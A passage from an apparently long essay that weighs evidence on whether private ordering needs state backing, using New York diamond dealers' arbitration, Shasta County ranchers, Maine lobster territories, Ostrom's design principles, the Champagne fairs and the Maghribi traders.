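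Richman's argument is convincing about thieves who vanish, but most people who lose an arbitration presumably don't vanish. A dealer who stays in New York to argue about the quality of a stone is likely to have a bank account and perhaps a house, which a court can seize without finding the stone. Richman accepts that courts are useful for recovering fixed and identifiable assets. If confirming an award in court were futile, it would be odd for the Club to have a surcharge for it, or for the winner in *Goldfinger v. Lisker* to have asked for it.

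Another of Richman's own examples shows dealers taking the courts seriously. In 2002 Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Texas, left a flawless 25.4-carat diamond worth at least $1.5 million with Boruch Twersky, a broker and Club member. Twersky refused to return it, claiming that it was security for about $200,000 of other stones that Stettner had agreed to buy. Stettner denied this and sued in a New York court. Twersky contested the suit rather than fleeing with the diamond. He argued that Stettner had signed a form submitting to the Club's arbitration, so the judge had no business hearing the case. Both men were relying on the state, Stettner to get the diamond back and Twersky to send the dispute to the Club.

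The photograph on the wall is also of little use against a thief who has fled. It keeps the thief out of the world's bourses, but the thief can still sell the stones on the black market. Courts and arbitrators can do little about this kind of theft. On Richman's account, the prospect of losing one's family and community is what deters it.

Richman also points to Mumbai, India's diamond centre, which handles about 95 per cent of the world's diamonds and, he writes, has no arbitrators. Dealers there settle their own disputes or, if they can't, ask a senior, respected dealer to decide, who seems to act much like an informal arbitrator. This is evidence that a diamond market can do without a formal tribunal, but Richman's article supports it by quoting only one confidential interview, from March 2008. Mumbai also has courts and police, and we can't tell from the interview whether its dealers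 would manage without them.

Trade between countries is probably better evidence for Richman's side than trade within either city. Most dealers often did business in foreign bourses, and Bernstein notes that many of the countries involved lacked well-functioning courts. A New York dealer who was owed money in one of them could expect little help from a judge there, but could expect the local bourse to enforce an award made in New York. Dealers kept trading on that basis, although each bourse promised to enforce foreign awards only as far as its country's law allowed.

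### Did the state push dealers out of its courts?

Bernstein and Richman both assume that the dealers left the public courts by choice. Sagy argues that states often deliberately push people into private ordering, and traces the Club's system to the Jewish Court of Arbitration. Two lawyers, one of them a rabbi, founded this tribunal to deal with quarrels among poor immigrants from eastern Europe. Prominent New York Jews worried that these quarrels would embarrass the community if public courts heard them. According to Sagy, the tribunal first sat on 18 February 1920, as soon as New York had passed an Arbitration Act that made courts enforce arbitrators' decisions.

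The Act is usually dated to April 1920, two months after that session, so the founders may have been counting on it but could not yet have used it. Sagy also doesn't show that the tribunal had any direct part in setting up the Diamond Dealers Club about a decade later. Sagy argues instead that both grew out of the same community and relied on that community to enforce their decisions.

There is better evidence that public officials steered people towards the Jewish Court. Civil courts and welfare agencies recommended it to those they thought it would suit. After one person slapped another at a concert of the Jewish Ministers and Cantors Association, a night-court magistrate learned that both were Jewish and sent them to the Jewish Court without hearing the details. That story comes from one of the court's founders, who had reason to advertise that public judges trusted it. But Sagy gives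 no example of an official sending a diamond dealer there. The people in these stories were mostly poor immigrants from the Lower East Side who used the court for free, while the Club's members paid $5,000 to join and had to wait to get in.

Sagy is more persuasive about why the dealers avoided courts. Jewish law had long forbidden Jews to take commercial disputes with each other to non-Jewish courts, and Orthodox Jews followed this rule in other trades as well, so the habit can't have arisen only because it suited the sale of diamonds. But the habit is also much older than New York, which counts against the idea that the state created the system. The 1920 Act made it easier to continue a tradition that immigrants had brought with them.

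Sagy also argues that private orders, including that of the Californian ranchers, mainly serve the people at the top. Some senior diamond dealers can trade with a disgraced colleague without harming their own reputations, and can even restore the colleague's good name, but lesser dealers can't risk such trades. People in the trade are also trusted partly because they are unable to leave. A young man with a wife, children and no income outside the community is safer to entrust with stones. Sagy concludes that leaving such a group is too hard for membership to count as a free choice. That seems too strong for wealthy dealers, but it may well be true of the cutters and brokers who work for them.

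### The boycott and antitrust law

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with somebody. American antitrust law has traditionally treated such agreements as illegal without asking whether they did any good. The Club's main penalty looks very much like a group boycott, so the government could have attacked the whole system. It took action over two boycotts, neither of which involved unpaid debts. AI companies that wanted to shun a reckless rival might face a similar antitrust problem.

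The first was a boycott of German diamonds. After the war, more than 80 per cent of the Club's members were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of victims there. In 1949 the Club resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods. The Department of Justice sued the Club and a smaller New York bourse in 1952. The clubs replied that their members were expressing horror at genocide, but they eventually stopped contesting the charge and paid a $250 fine. The Club also added a ban on restraints of trade to its bylaws.

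The second case did more to change how the Club worked. In 1978 the dealer Martin Rapaport began publishing a weekly list of diamond prices, which many other dealers considered too low. Lawyers for unnamed dealers asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, to investigate him for price fixing. The FTC found no evidence of a conspiracy and closed the matter in June 1982. That month Rapaport harshly criticized diamond investment firms in a trade magazine. Many of the firms belonged to prominent Club members, and the Club's board voted to expel him. A Jewish religious court ordered him to stop publishing the list and threatened excommunication. He also received death threats.

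Rapaport sued the Club for readmission and $55 million. In 1984 the FTC began to investigate the Club itself. Rapaport and the Club settled early in 1986. The Club readmitted him, the list continued, and later that year he became a director.

Bernstein concludes that the Club can drive people out only for reasons that matter in the market, such as bad debts, and that it failed to drive out Rapaport because he had always met his obligations. Richman concludes that established dealers can use their power to exclude against an innovator. Bernstein's explanation gives too little weight to the state. The Club settled after more than three years of conflict, while it faced a large claim and federal investigators were issuing subpoenas. Perhaps dealers would have kept buying Rapaport's price list anyway, but this case can't show that the market alone would have saved him.

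The threat of government intervention made the Club more lenient, although governments often use such threats to make an industry police its members more strictly. Because the Club feared more lawsuits and renewed attention from the FTC, it became reluctant to expel people and started to wait for a court order. Members began to bring lawyers to hearings routinely, and the arbitrators grew more hesitant to depart from New York law.

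Richman wants antitrust judges to weigh each boycott on its merits. They would allow dealers to shun someone who breaks contracts that the courts can't enforce, but not someone who undercuts them or offends their politics. This is sensible, and it would protect people like Rapaport. It would also make the dealers' strongest private penalty depend on whether a judge thought they had a good reason to use it.

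### How trust broke down

In 2009, Richman described the diamond trade as a $60 billion industry that did not need the courts and that the courts could not have sustained. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reported that trust among diamond merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

Some of the strains were already visible in 1992. Grading certificates, which laboratories began issuing in the late 1970s, let people with little knowledge of gems enter the trade. Together with price lists, they also made the market more competitive and cut manufacturers' profits. The trade was spreading to new centres, many in Asia, where dealers did not share a religion or a neighbourhood with their partners in New York. Younger dealers knew their trading partners less well and put more in writing. The president of the world federation told Bernstein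 of a fear that the trade would slowly lose its independence from the law unless arbitration became quicker and more predictable. De Beers was also losing its hold, as producers in Canada, Russia and Australia looked for ways to sell directly to the cutting centres.

Changes like these would make cheating more attractive in the repeated game. If the yearly value of a place in the trade falls from $100,000 to $50,000, expulsion costs the dealer in the earlier example $450,000 instead of $900,000. Family and community then have to do more to deter cheating, and they have less influence over newcomers from outside. This is a plausible reason for the decline, although a trade that depends on reputation could also break down after a few large defaults or a few arbitrations that dealers thought unfair.

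Whatever caused the dealers to lose faith in their system, the winner of an arbitration could still ask a New York judge to confirm the award. Court enforcement was therefore not enough to sustain their private order, which supports Richman's view that the order never depended mainly on it. It is harder to say whether the dealers could have managed without the courts in their best years, because the courts were available then too.

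## California ranchers and Maine lobster fishers

When Ellickson studied the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, in the far north of California, they settled nearly all their quarrels over stray cattle without lawyers, and they had nothing as formal as the diamond dealers' arbitration. Lobster fishers in Maine defend stretches of sea they cannot legally own. Both groups look like better evidence against Hobbes than the dealers, because neither has arbitrators whose awards a court would confirm. But the ranchers held their land by legal title and took some complaints to elected officials, and the fishers needed a licence to put a trap in the water.

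### Whose grass?

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) draws on 73 interviews, most of them from the summer of 1982. Almost everyone thought owners should keep their animals off other people's land. Someone who found a stray was supposed to phone the owner, help retrieve it and overlook minor damage. Neighbours gossiped about repeatedly careless owners. If that failed, they might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

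A norm against grazing on a neighbour's grass is of little use unless people agree whose grass it is, and the ranchers relied heavily on property law for that. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, complains that Ellickson treats law as the technical rules on trespass and overlooks ownership, even though it appears throughout his account. For example, a ridge or a gully becomes a legal boundary when it is written into a lease.

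Ellickson's own footnotes support this. The United States had given the Southern Pacific Railroad alternate square miles of the grassy plains near Redding, the county seat, as a reward for laying track. In the 1920s the railroad sold most of this land for $2.50 to $5 an acre. The old ranching families bought it, joined up their holdings, fenced them and stopped letting their herds run loose. Federal agencies still owned about 42 per cent of the county. Ellickson's "traditionalists", cattlemen who let their herds roam the mountains in summer, leased forest from these agencies and from timber companies. A traditionalist with only 100 animals might lease an area as large as San Francisco.

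Groups can sometimes work out property rights for themselves, as Ellickson believes whalers did. The ranchers of 1982 did not have to, because governments and land registries had done it for them. Defining property is the easiest of the five kinds of state support to overlook, since it causes so little trouble when it works.

### The power to close the range

The state also decided who was responsible for stray cattle. In 1850 California adopted an open-range rule, under which farmers could claim damages only if they had put up a "lawful fence". In 1915 the legislature reversed the rule for most of the state but left it in force in six northern counties, including Shasta. In 1945 it gave Shasta's elected board of supervisors the power to close the range one area at a time, which no other county in California could do for the next 29 years. By 1981 the board had closed 28 areas, most of them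 close to Redding.

On closed range, owners must pay for the damage their cattle do while trespassing, even if they were careful. On open range, even a careless owner usually owes nothing for cattle that stray onto unfenced land. The owner is still liable if the cattle break through a lawful fence (three tight strands of barbed wire on posts no more than 16½ feet apart) or if the owner drives them onto the land on purpose.

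The board made its most important closure in 1973, around the hamlet of Round Mountain. Three traditionalists had let cattle drift down from the mountains into an area where newcomers were building houses on small plots. That summer, mountain cattle got into one farmer's unfenced alfalfa field more than a dozen times. The farmer phoned John Caton, the local supervisor, after each visit. Seventy-two people signed a petition, and in December the board voted 4 to 1 to close 56 square miles. Angry cattlemen named the area "Caton's Folly". Over the next decade, Caton persuaded the board to reject every other closure in that part of the county.

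Sagy sees this as a story about power, arguing that the 1945 statute handed the state's job of making rules to a local body that the ranchers could dominate. The Cattlemen's Association did not send anyone to the 1973 hearing, supposedly because ridicule was more effective than a vote.

Caton's change of heart fits this account, but the ranchers' absence from the hearing does not. They lost the vote, and according to Ellickson most of them soon regretted not fighting it. When a petition to close 96 square miles around nearby Oak Run reached the board in 1982, they turned up in large numbers. The petition had 42 signatures. A counter-petition organised by a small-scale sheep farmer and a ranchette owner had 146, while the big ranchers' own petition had only 24. Some of the 146 may have signed to please powerful neighbours, but judging by the numbers, many ordinary residents seem to have liked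 the open range.

### A man who did not care what people said

The trouble at Oak Run came mainly from one man, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. By 1981 Ellis was running two to three thousand cattle across other people's land. The neighbours tried gossip, but it had no effect. They then complained to the directors of the Cattlemen's Association, expecting Ellis to care what other big ranchers thought, but he did not. Some residents apparently began stealing the cattle, and one joked that Ellis should have a T-shirt printed saying that everyone in Oak Run ate his beef.

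Ellis finally acted when Caton, an official, threatened to support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of the Oak Run Road, where cars kept hitting cattle. Ellis put up the fence just before the hearing, at a cost of perhaps $10,000, and Caton then opposed the closure. By that time beef prices had fallen and Ellis's banks had begun to repossess the herd. Ellis ordered the ranch hands to tear the fence down, then left the county in May 1982.

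Informal sanctions therefore failed against the person who most needed restraining. The threat of a new rule got the fence built, and the banks' legal right to seize the cattle ended the problem. Caton's predecessor had used the same threat more broadly, calling an area's ranchers together and advising them to pressure an offender or risk losing the open range. When ranchers pressure a neighbour after such a warning, part of that pressure comes from the state, even though it may look like private ordering.

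Ellickson treats Ellis and the few residents who hired lawyers as exceptions who had never learned the local norms. Yngvesson objects that fights like this one help decide the county's norms, because they settle whether traditional cattlemen or newcomers get their way. The objection seems right about Oak Run, where people were arguing about the future of open grazing as well as Ellis's behavior. Either way, a theory of order has to cover people who don't fit in, and Hobbes's argument is largely about them.

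### Did officials keep the victims quiet?

Yngvesson and Sagy also argue, more broadly, that the norm of putting up with damage favoured the ranchers, who owned most of the cattle, and that county officials helped maintain it. Ranchette owners had fewer friends in local government and less power to retaliate. Yngvesson argues that open-range law led them to see a trampled garden as a fact of country life rather than an injury.

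The main evidence for this is the work of Brad Bogue, the county's animal control officer. When ranchette owners on open range phoned about mountain cattle, Bogue told them about the cattlemen's rights. In most years his office impounded no cattle and issued no trespass citations. Sagy argues that officials like Bogue steered victims away from the legal system by telling them about the ranchers' rights but not about their own rights to seize the animals, sue or seek an injunction.

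That is too harsh on Bogue. Without a lawful fence, victims on open range could not legally seize a stray or claim damages, and ranchette owners rarely fenced their land unless they kept livestock. They had a claim if somebody had driven the cattle in deliberately, but Bogue didn't know that. Ellickson reports that Bogue would find the cattle's owner, ask for their prompt removal, and explain why taking better care of them was in the owner's interest. Sagy writes that officials usually turned ranchette owners away, whereas Ellickson found that their calls usually got the animals removed. The victims still had to replant their own gardens, so Bogue's mediation favoured the ranchers, though probably not intentionally.

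Sagy's stronger example is a rancher who told a law enforcement official that he planned to castrate a neighbour's troublesome bull. The official promised to have "deaf ears", and the rancher says he then did it. A ranchette owner new to the county might not have got the same promise.

Sagy also points out that ranchers who fenced their land, and had no need of the open range, still opposed closures. Sagy takes this as a sign that they sided with their class against their own interests. A simpler explanation is that their cattle sometimes escaped too, because no rancher could keep miles of ageing fence in perfect repair, and they believed a closure would make them pay more when this happened.

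Yngvesson offers a different reason why people rarely sued. Courts often dismiss quarrels between neighbours as trivial or send them to mediation, and a lawsuit can easily cost more than the damage. In the one formal trespass suit that Ellickson found in the area, Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner, sued Ellis for $750 after feeding three of Ellis's cattle for months. Ellis countersued for $11,500, accusing Heinz of shooting two others, which Heinz denied. Almost a year later they settled, and Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $300 in damages and $100 towards a lawyer. People who saw this could decide not to sue because it wasn't worth the trouble, even if they cared little about being good neighbours.

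### Neighbours who got the law wrong

If the norms depended on trespass law, people would have to know something about it. Ellickson found nobody in the county, lay or professional, with a complete working knowledge of the rules. Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew whether they lived on open or closed range, although recent fights over closures had probably made them unusually aware of this. Beyond that, they simplified the law, believing that the cattleman had all the rights on open range and the victim had them all on closed range. Nobody he interviewed thought that Ellis might have broken the law by herding cattle across other people's land.

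The professionals did worse in some ways. Judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters tended to think, wrongly, that ranchers on closed range had to pay only if they had been negligent. One adjuster believed that the whole county was closed range. Another thought "closed range" meant fenced land. Two more knew the difference but implied that they would not check which kind of range a claim came from.

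Ellickson therefore concludes that residents settled these disputes beyond the shadow of the law. His best evidence comes from closed range, where victims had the strongest legal rights. If open-range law had taught people to put up with damage, those on closed range should have been quicker to demand money, but they weren't. About half of the landowners whom Ellickson quotes on why they did not sue had land on closed range. One rancher insisted on paying for a neighbour's ruined corn and said he would have felt equally responsible under either rule. This evidence is a good answer to Yngvesson's claim about open-range law, but not to her point that lawsuits were seldom worth the trouble.

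The law did, however, affect how many cattle were loose. Residents believed that a closure made ranchers much more liable when a car hit a cow. They overestimated the change, but fear of liability made traditionalists reluctant to let cattle roam on closed range. In the alfalfa field near Round Mountain, trespasses fell from almost one a week in 1973 to a couple a year in the early 1980s, after many ranchers had given up their mountain leases. Ellickson does not say that the closure caused them to leave, but if it did, a law that people misunderstood reduced trespasses more than years of phone calls had.

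Caplan's summary of Ellickson, that order does not require law, goes well beyond this evidence, which concerns only one branch of law.

### Force without permission

Residents of Shasta County kept order partly by breaking state law. Killing trespassing livestock is a crime in California, yet six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to do it, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. He considered fear of physical retaliation one of the main reasons owners kept their animals under control, and traditionalists admitted that they worried about poison and bullets.

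Ellickson later defended the general point in *Forceful Self-Help and Private Voice* (2018). He argues that legal scholars exaggerate the importance of law because they overlook how much misconduct people deter by themselves, through measures ranging from gossip to violent self-defence. He also argues that no state can in practice achieve a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which the sociologist Max Weber made the defining feature of the state.

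This is a difficulty for the state-background objection, because critics can hardly credit the state with supplying a penalty it had outlawed. They can still say that officials chose to ignore the penalty, as with the bull, or that the police limited how far it went. The violence in Ellickson's interviews was against cattle, not their owners, and a rancher who shot a neighbour would have gone to prison.

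Violence over cattle has not always stayed within those bounds. In nineteenth-century Wyoming, some farmers shot trespassing cattle for winter beef instead of paying for a fence. Ellickson mentions in a footnote that big cattle companies there raised an army and invaded Johnson County to stop small ranchers from using violence against their herds. The comparison with California is loose, because much more was at stake in Wyoming than a little lost alfalfa. But it suggests that self-help works best when something prevents each side from escalating.

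### Lobster territories

Maine lobster fishers went further than the ranchers and enforced boundaries that the law did not recognise. The anthropologist James Acheson began fieldwork among them in the 1970s and described their system in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). Under state law at that time, anyone with a lobster licence could set traps almost anywhere in the state's waters. In practice, the fishers of each harbour formed a group, which Acheson calls a harbour gang, and held their own territory. A newcomer needed the gang's acceptance as well as a licence, and could then fish only where the gang fished.

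Someone who set traps in another gang's territory usually got a warning first, such as a trap door left open or a couple of knots tied round a buoy. If the traps stayed, somebody would cut the line between the buoy and the trap, leaving the trap on the seabed where its owner was unlikely to find it. Cutting lines is illegal and fishers can lose their licences for it, so the cutters worked in secret. Victims seldom went to the authorities, preferring to move their traps or retaliate. Retaliation could grow into a "cut war" in which both sides lost a lot of gear, so most fishers had good reason to stop at a warning.

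The territories may also have helped conserve lobsters. Acheson distinguished harbours whose grounds overlapped with their neighbours' from a few places, mostly islands, where fishers defended the whole boundary. These fishers let in fewer boats and caught more and larger lobsters per trap. This fits the idea that keeping people out left more lobsters to grow, although the islands might also have had better fishing grounds to start with. Property law helped in some of these places too, because families who owned an island claimed the fishing around it, even though the deed did not give them that right.

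Lobster territories are harder to attribute to the state than the norms of Shasta County. The state didn't define the territories, and it prohibited cutting intruders' traps, the penalty that protected them. Fishers still kept out people from other harbours for generations. The state did supply the police, who discouraged fishers from attacking each other instead of cutting traps. For decades it also sold licences cheaply, but generally only to residents of Maine, so most potential intruders lived along the same coast, where other fishers could gossip about them and cut their traps.

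### What the fishers could not do alone

Harbour gangs were good at keeping people out but much worse at limiting how much their own members fished. An extra trap mostly catches lobsters that would otherwise have ended up in somebody else's. All fishers might save money if everybody set fewer traps, but anyone who cuts back alone gives part of the catch to the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Pat and Chris faced, with hundreds of players who cannot easily see how many traps the others have on the bottom. Fishers on a few small islands agreed on their own limits, but elsewhere the number of traps kept growing.

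The fishers turned to the state for rules like this. In *Capturing the Commons* (2003), Acheson describes how they lobbied for many of Maine's conservation laws. These laws made it illegal to keep lobsters below a minimum size and, from the 1930s, above a maximum size. Law and custom worked together most closely in protecting breeding females. A fisher who caught a lobster carrying eggs would cut a V-shaped notch in its tail and throw it back. Fishers did this voluntarily for many years, but it worked because the law forbade anyone to sell a notched lobster, even after it had shed its eggs. Wardens enforced these laws, and fishers helped by looking down on colleagues who broke them.

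A limit on traps took much longer. Many fishers wanted one, but they could not agree on a number that suited both crowded bays and open water, and bill after bill failed. In 1995 the legislature got round the disagreement by setting a statewide ceiling, at first 1,200 traps per fisher, and providing for local zones with elected councils. Licence holders in a zone could vote to lower the number of traps per fisher, limit the number on one line, or restrict fishing hours. If two-thirds of those voting agreed, the state's commissioner of marine resources could turn the proposal into a regulation for wardens to enforce. Fishers also had to tag each trap so that wardens could check the numbers. Within a few years, zones had voted for limits well below the original ceiling.

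The zones did not give legal force to the harbour territories, which were much smaller. Only a few groups won legal recognition for their territories. The fishers of Monhegan, an island about ten miles offshore, had long fished the surrounding waters in winter and left them alone in summer, and a state law backed the closed season. In the mid-1990s, fishers from the mainland harbour of Friendship challenged their claim to those waters. The islanders could have fought back by cutting traps, but they were outnumbered, so they went to the legislature, which in 1998 passed a law that in effect reserved the area for them.

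Monhegan's fishers kept rivals away for most of a century through an informal claim, but they needed the state when a larger group stopped respecting it. Their earlier success therefore doesn't show that the claim would have survived without a legislature to turn to. Informal order also fell short in the fight over trap limits, because each fisher had a reason to set more traps even without anyone threatening them or invading their waters.

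### Ostrom on recognition and nesting

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for the conditions under which people manage a shared resource successfully for a long time. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests, irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and several less successful cases. Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from them. Maine lobster fishers would recognize several, including clear boundaries, users who watch each other, and penalties that start small. The last two of the eight concern a group's relations with the authorities above it.

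Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside governments must not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. She reasoned that if fishers agree to take turns at the best spots but officials don't recognise the agreement, anyone who dislikes their turn can appeal to the officials, and the agreement soon collapses. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for their starting positions and left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police. But in one Nova Scotian harbour, federal officials wanted uniform rules for the whole coast and did not recognise the fishers' own system, which Ostrom judged fragile.

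The eighth principle requires users of a resource that belongs to a larger system to organise in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones. Spanish farmers who share a canal can decide whose turn it is to take water, but they also need an arrangement with farmers on the other canals along the same river, and all of them operate under regional and national governments. Maine's zones added a middle layer. A harbour is too small to limit the traps in a whole bay, and a single trap limit for the entire coast had proved impossible to agree on.

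Ostrom lists government tolerance among the conditions for a lasting commons, but that tolerance can be very slight. Maine never approved of harbour territories and punished people it caught defending them, but it didn't try hard enough to destroy the system. Ostrom also avoided claiming that every principle was strictly necessary.

Ostrom's evidence gives Hobbes less support than one might expect. A group with no government above it satisfies the seventh principle automatically, since nobody is there to overrule it. The evidence shows that a hostile state can wreck a commons, but not that a commons needs a state. However, nearly all the cases come from inside working states, so they provide little evidence of how the same pastures and fisheries would have fared with no state to keep the peace.

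## Merchants at the Champagne fairs and in the Maghribi network

Shasta's ranchers and Maine's fishers each had a single state government above them, but medieval merchants traded across borders. If a Fleming sold an Italian bad cloth and went home, no single ruler could easily make the Fleming pay. Long-distance trade still grew quickly, and economists have used two groups of merchants to explain how. One group met at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. The other, the Maghribis, was a network of Jewish traders from North Africa. Scholars disagree in both cases about who enforced the bargains.

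### Judges without police

The best-known account of the fairs is a model. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, imagine traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about each other's past. Shunning cheats can't work there, because nobody knows whom to shun. So the model adds a judge, the "law merchant", who has good records but no police. Each deal then goes like this:

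1. Before trading, each side can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can pay to complain, but only after having consulted the judge in step 1.
4. The judge works out what happened and awards damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. If the cheat refuses, the judge records it, and no later partner will deal honestly with that trader.

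Suppose an honest trade earns each side 10, the judge's fee is 1, and each period counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Good standing is then worth 0.9 × 9/0.1 = 81. Suppose also that cheating gains a trader an extra 50 and that complaining costs the victim 20. Damages of 60 would keep everyone honest, because they exceed both the gain from cheating and the cost of complaining but are less than the 81 a cheat would lose by refusing to pay. Damages of 90 would fail, because the cheat would refuse to pay and the victim would therefore not bother to complain. If the extra gain from cheating were above 81, no award would work.

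Traders also have a selfish reason to pay the judge's consultation fee, because anyone who doesn't pay loses the right to complain, and a partner can then cheat them safely.

In an extension of the model, a corrupt judge threatens to report a nonexistent judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Traders refuse because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again, and the judge gains nothing by losing a customer. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real judgment, and they left that problem open. Guha's *Collusion at Champagne* argues that the model can't withstand this sort of collusion and proposes another, with a rival fair and a guild that punishes corrupt judges.

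The 1990 article is vaguer about history than its reputation suggests. Milgrom and colleagues describe merchants as trading without state enforcement of contracts, but they allow that the judge "might be a local official". They admit that merchants at the fairs did not have to consult anyone before a deal, and suggest that controls on entry served the same purpose by keeping out people with unpaid judgments. They also write that merchants caught cheating at a fair went to jail, which fits poorly with their account of judges without police.

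### Who judged the merchants at Champagne

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie went through the published documents and older histories of the fairs in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011). They concluded that there were no private judges. The fairs took place six times a year in four towns, for about six weeks each, and merchants came mainly to exchange cloth from Flanders and France for spices and luxuries from the Mediterranean. Several public courts competed to hear their disputes:

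| Court | Who stood behind it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-wardens | The count of Champagne, who appointed them | Sealed contracts and heard complaints about debts throughout each fair. By the 1260s they could fine, jail and confiscate |
| Bailiffs and provosts | The count | Heard merchants' cases. The provosts sat in a wooden lodge that went up at each fair |
| Town courts | The fair towns, under charters from the count | Gave foreign merchants an alternative, and kept part of the fines |
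| Church courts | Local religious houses and, on appeal, the Pope | Sealed contracts and judged disputes, with excommunication for debtors who still would not pay |

Merchants who lost before the wardens could appeal to the count's high court and later to the Parlement de Paris, the French king's court. A Genoese merchant appealed in 1306 after the wardens rejected his claim against another Italian. Foreigners also chose to use the town courts, which had good reason to treat them well because court fees were the towns' only regular revenue. The priory at Provins had the right to judge every case in the town during the first week of the autumn fair. By custom, it sat until midnight on the last day of that week to get through its cases.

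The count's officials policed the streets. The wardens could seize the goods of a debtor who was still in Champagne, but one who had gone home was harder to reach. From about 1260 the wardens wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor was, asking them to collect the money or send the debtor back. After at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor listened to the Florentine and decided that there was no debt, so the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London. Other authorities stalled, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

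So the count could use force at home, but he could make London obey only by threatening to close a valuable market to its merchants. This is close to the penalty in the 1990 model, though at Champagne officials imposed it. Edwards and Ogilvie also find no evidence that the wardens used bans to enforce commercial debts before 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished for eighty years. They suggest that a debtor could escape the courts only by staying away for good, which meant giving up the best market in Europe. Milgrom's traders face much the same choice when they compare 60 with 81, but a debtor who returned to Champagne risked jail as well as a bad reputation.

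The evidence of courts refutes the claim that merchants at the fairs had no state enforcement, but it doesn't show that courts were the main reason merchants kept their agreements. Edwards and Ogilvie think merchants almost certainly relied on reputation as well, and nobody can count the debts that merchants paid without considering the wardens.

The economist Avner Greif argues instead that each merchant's home community answered for its members' debts at the fairs. If one Florentine defaulted, all Florentines risked losing their goods, so Florence had a reason to make its merchants pay. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that only the Italians and Provençals ever had consuls who could judge their own merchants at the fairs, and not before 1245. The important Flemish merchants never had any. In the London case, the wardens threatened the merchants of the city whose court had refused to help, not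 the debtor's fellow Florentines.

### How rulers made and ruined the fairs

Besides running courts, the counts made treaties with neighbouring princes to protect merchants on the road, built canals and fortifications, and guaranteed loans to nobles and abbeys that lenders could not easily sue. They also avoided giving local merchants privileges over foreigners. The fairs made the counts rich, so they had little need to sell such privileges for money.

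In 1285 Champagne passed to the French crown, and Philip IV treated the merchants as a source of money. In 1291 he had Italian merchants arrested and released them only when they agreed to pay. On 2 January 1297, at the opening of the Lagny fair, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants and sold their goods for the king's benefit. The fair authorities then banned Flemings whom the seizure had left unable to pay their debts. In 1303 Philip prohibited the export of wool and cloth, goods that had been central to the fairs' business.

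Taxes from five of the six fairs raised about 5,800 livres around 1275 and 8,383 in 1296, but only 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 around 1310. New taxes in the 1290s may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the same fairs had raised at least 4,360 in an earlier year, before those taxes existed, so the fall looks real. Edwards and Ogilvie reject several other explanations for it, including the growth of Italian cloth-making, which came too late, and the new sea routes to Flanders, which cost more than going overland. They accept that wars across Europe after about 1315 made the decline permanent.

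The timing is good evidence that a ruler can ruin a market, but weaker evidence that merchants depended on the ruler's courts, because the courts kept operating while trade collapsed. At the summer fair in Troyes, fees for sealing debts rose from 67 livres in 1288 to 466 around 1320. The merchants had lost their safety from the king, who caused the kind of insecurity that Hobbes recommends a sovereign to cure.

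### Was there a merchants' law?

Milgrom and colleagues also accept an older account, that medieval merchants developed their own uniform code, the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant, which governed most commercial dealings in Europe by the end of the eleventh century. If merchants wrote the law that the judges applied, it matters less who employed those judges.

Legal historians have largely refuted this story. Stephen Sachs, in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), studied the unusually full court rolls of the fair at St Ives in England. Sachs found that merchants there were substantially under local control, and that commercial rules varied from one town or fair to another. Emily Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argues that the commercial rules that did spread widely came from contracts and statutes, since custom tends to change when people carry it somewhere new.

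The evidence from Champagne is thin, but it fits. The wardens' court promised speed, with three sittings a day and adjournments of only one day, but some cases took years. The term "law merchant" never appears in the surviving records of the courts there. The wardens did appeal to the "custom of the fairs", but Edwards and Ogilvie trace this custom to privileges that the public authorities had granted.

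Kadens adds that merchants did not need a uniform law, because brokers and other go-betweens could guide them through local customs. This slightly helps the case for private ordering, since the absence of a private code doesn't prove that trade depended on a public one.

### The Maghribi letters

The Maghribi traders worked in the eleventh century, mostly in the Muslim Mediterranean. Their papers survive because a synagogue in Fustat (old Cairo) kept a storeroom, the Geniza, for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. A trader in Fustat often sent goods to an agent in Tunisia or Sicily, who sold them and sent back the money. The agent could keep some of it and blame a bad market, and the trader could not easily check.

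*The Maghribi traders* (2012) defends Greif's explanation that the traders formed a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose work from the others too. Even merchants with no part in the quarrel had reason to avoid the cheat, because an agent with a bad name has less future business to lose and is therefore more likely to cheat the next employer. Each merchant does better by hiring someone else, as long as everyone expects the others to do the same.

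Greif draws on 818 published documents, most of them letters, but the direct evidence in dispute consists of five episodes. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive letters from him. Samḥūn ben Da'ud complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. A trader in Palermo defended an agent there to a merchant in Fustat and wrote that the quarrel worried them all. Khallūf ben Mūsā sold another man's pepper cheaply, then got a better price for his own and shared the gain, although no law required it. And when word spread that Yaḥyā ben Mūsā had kept money belonging to a merchant in Fustat, people who owed Yaḥyā money refused to pay.

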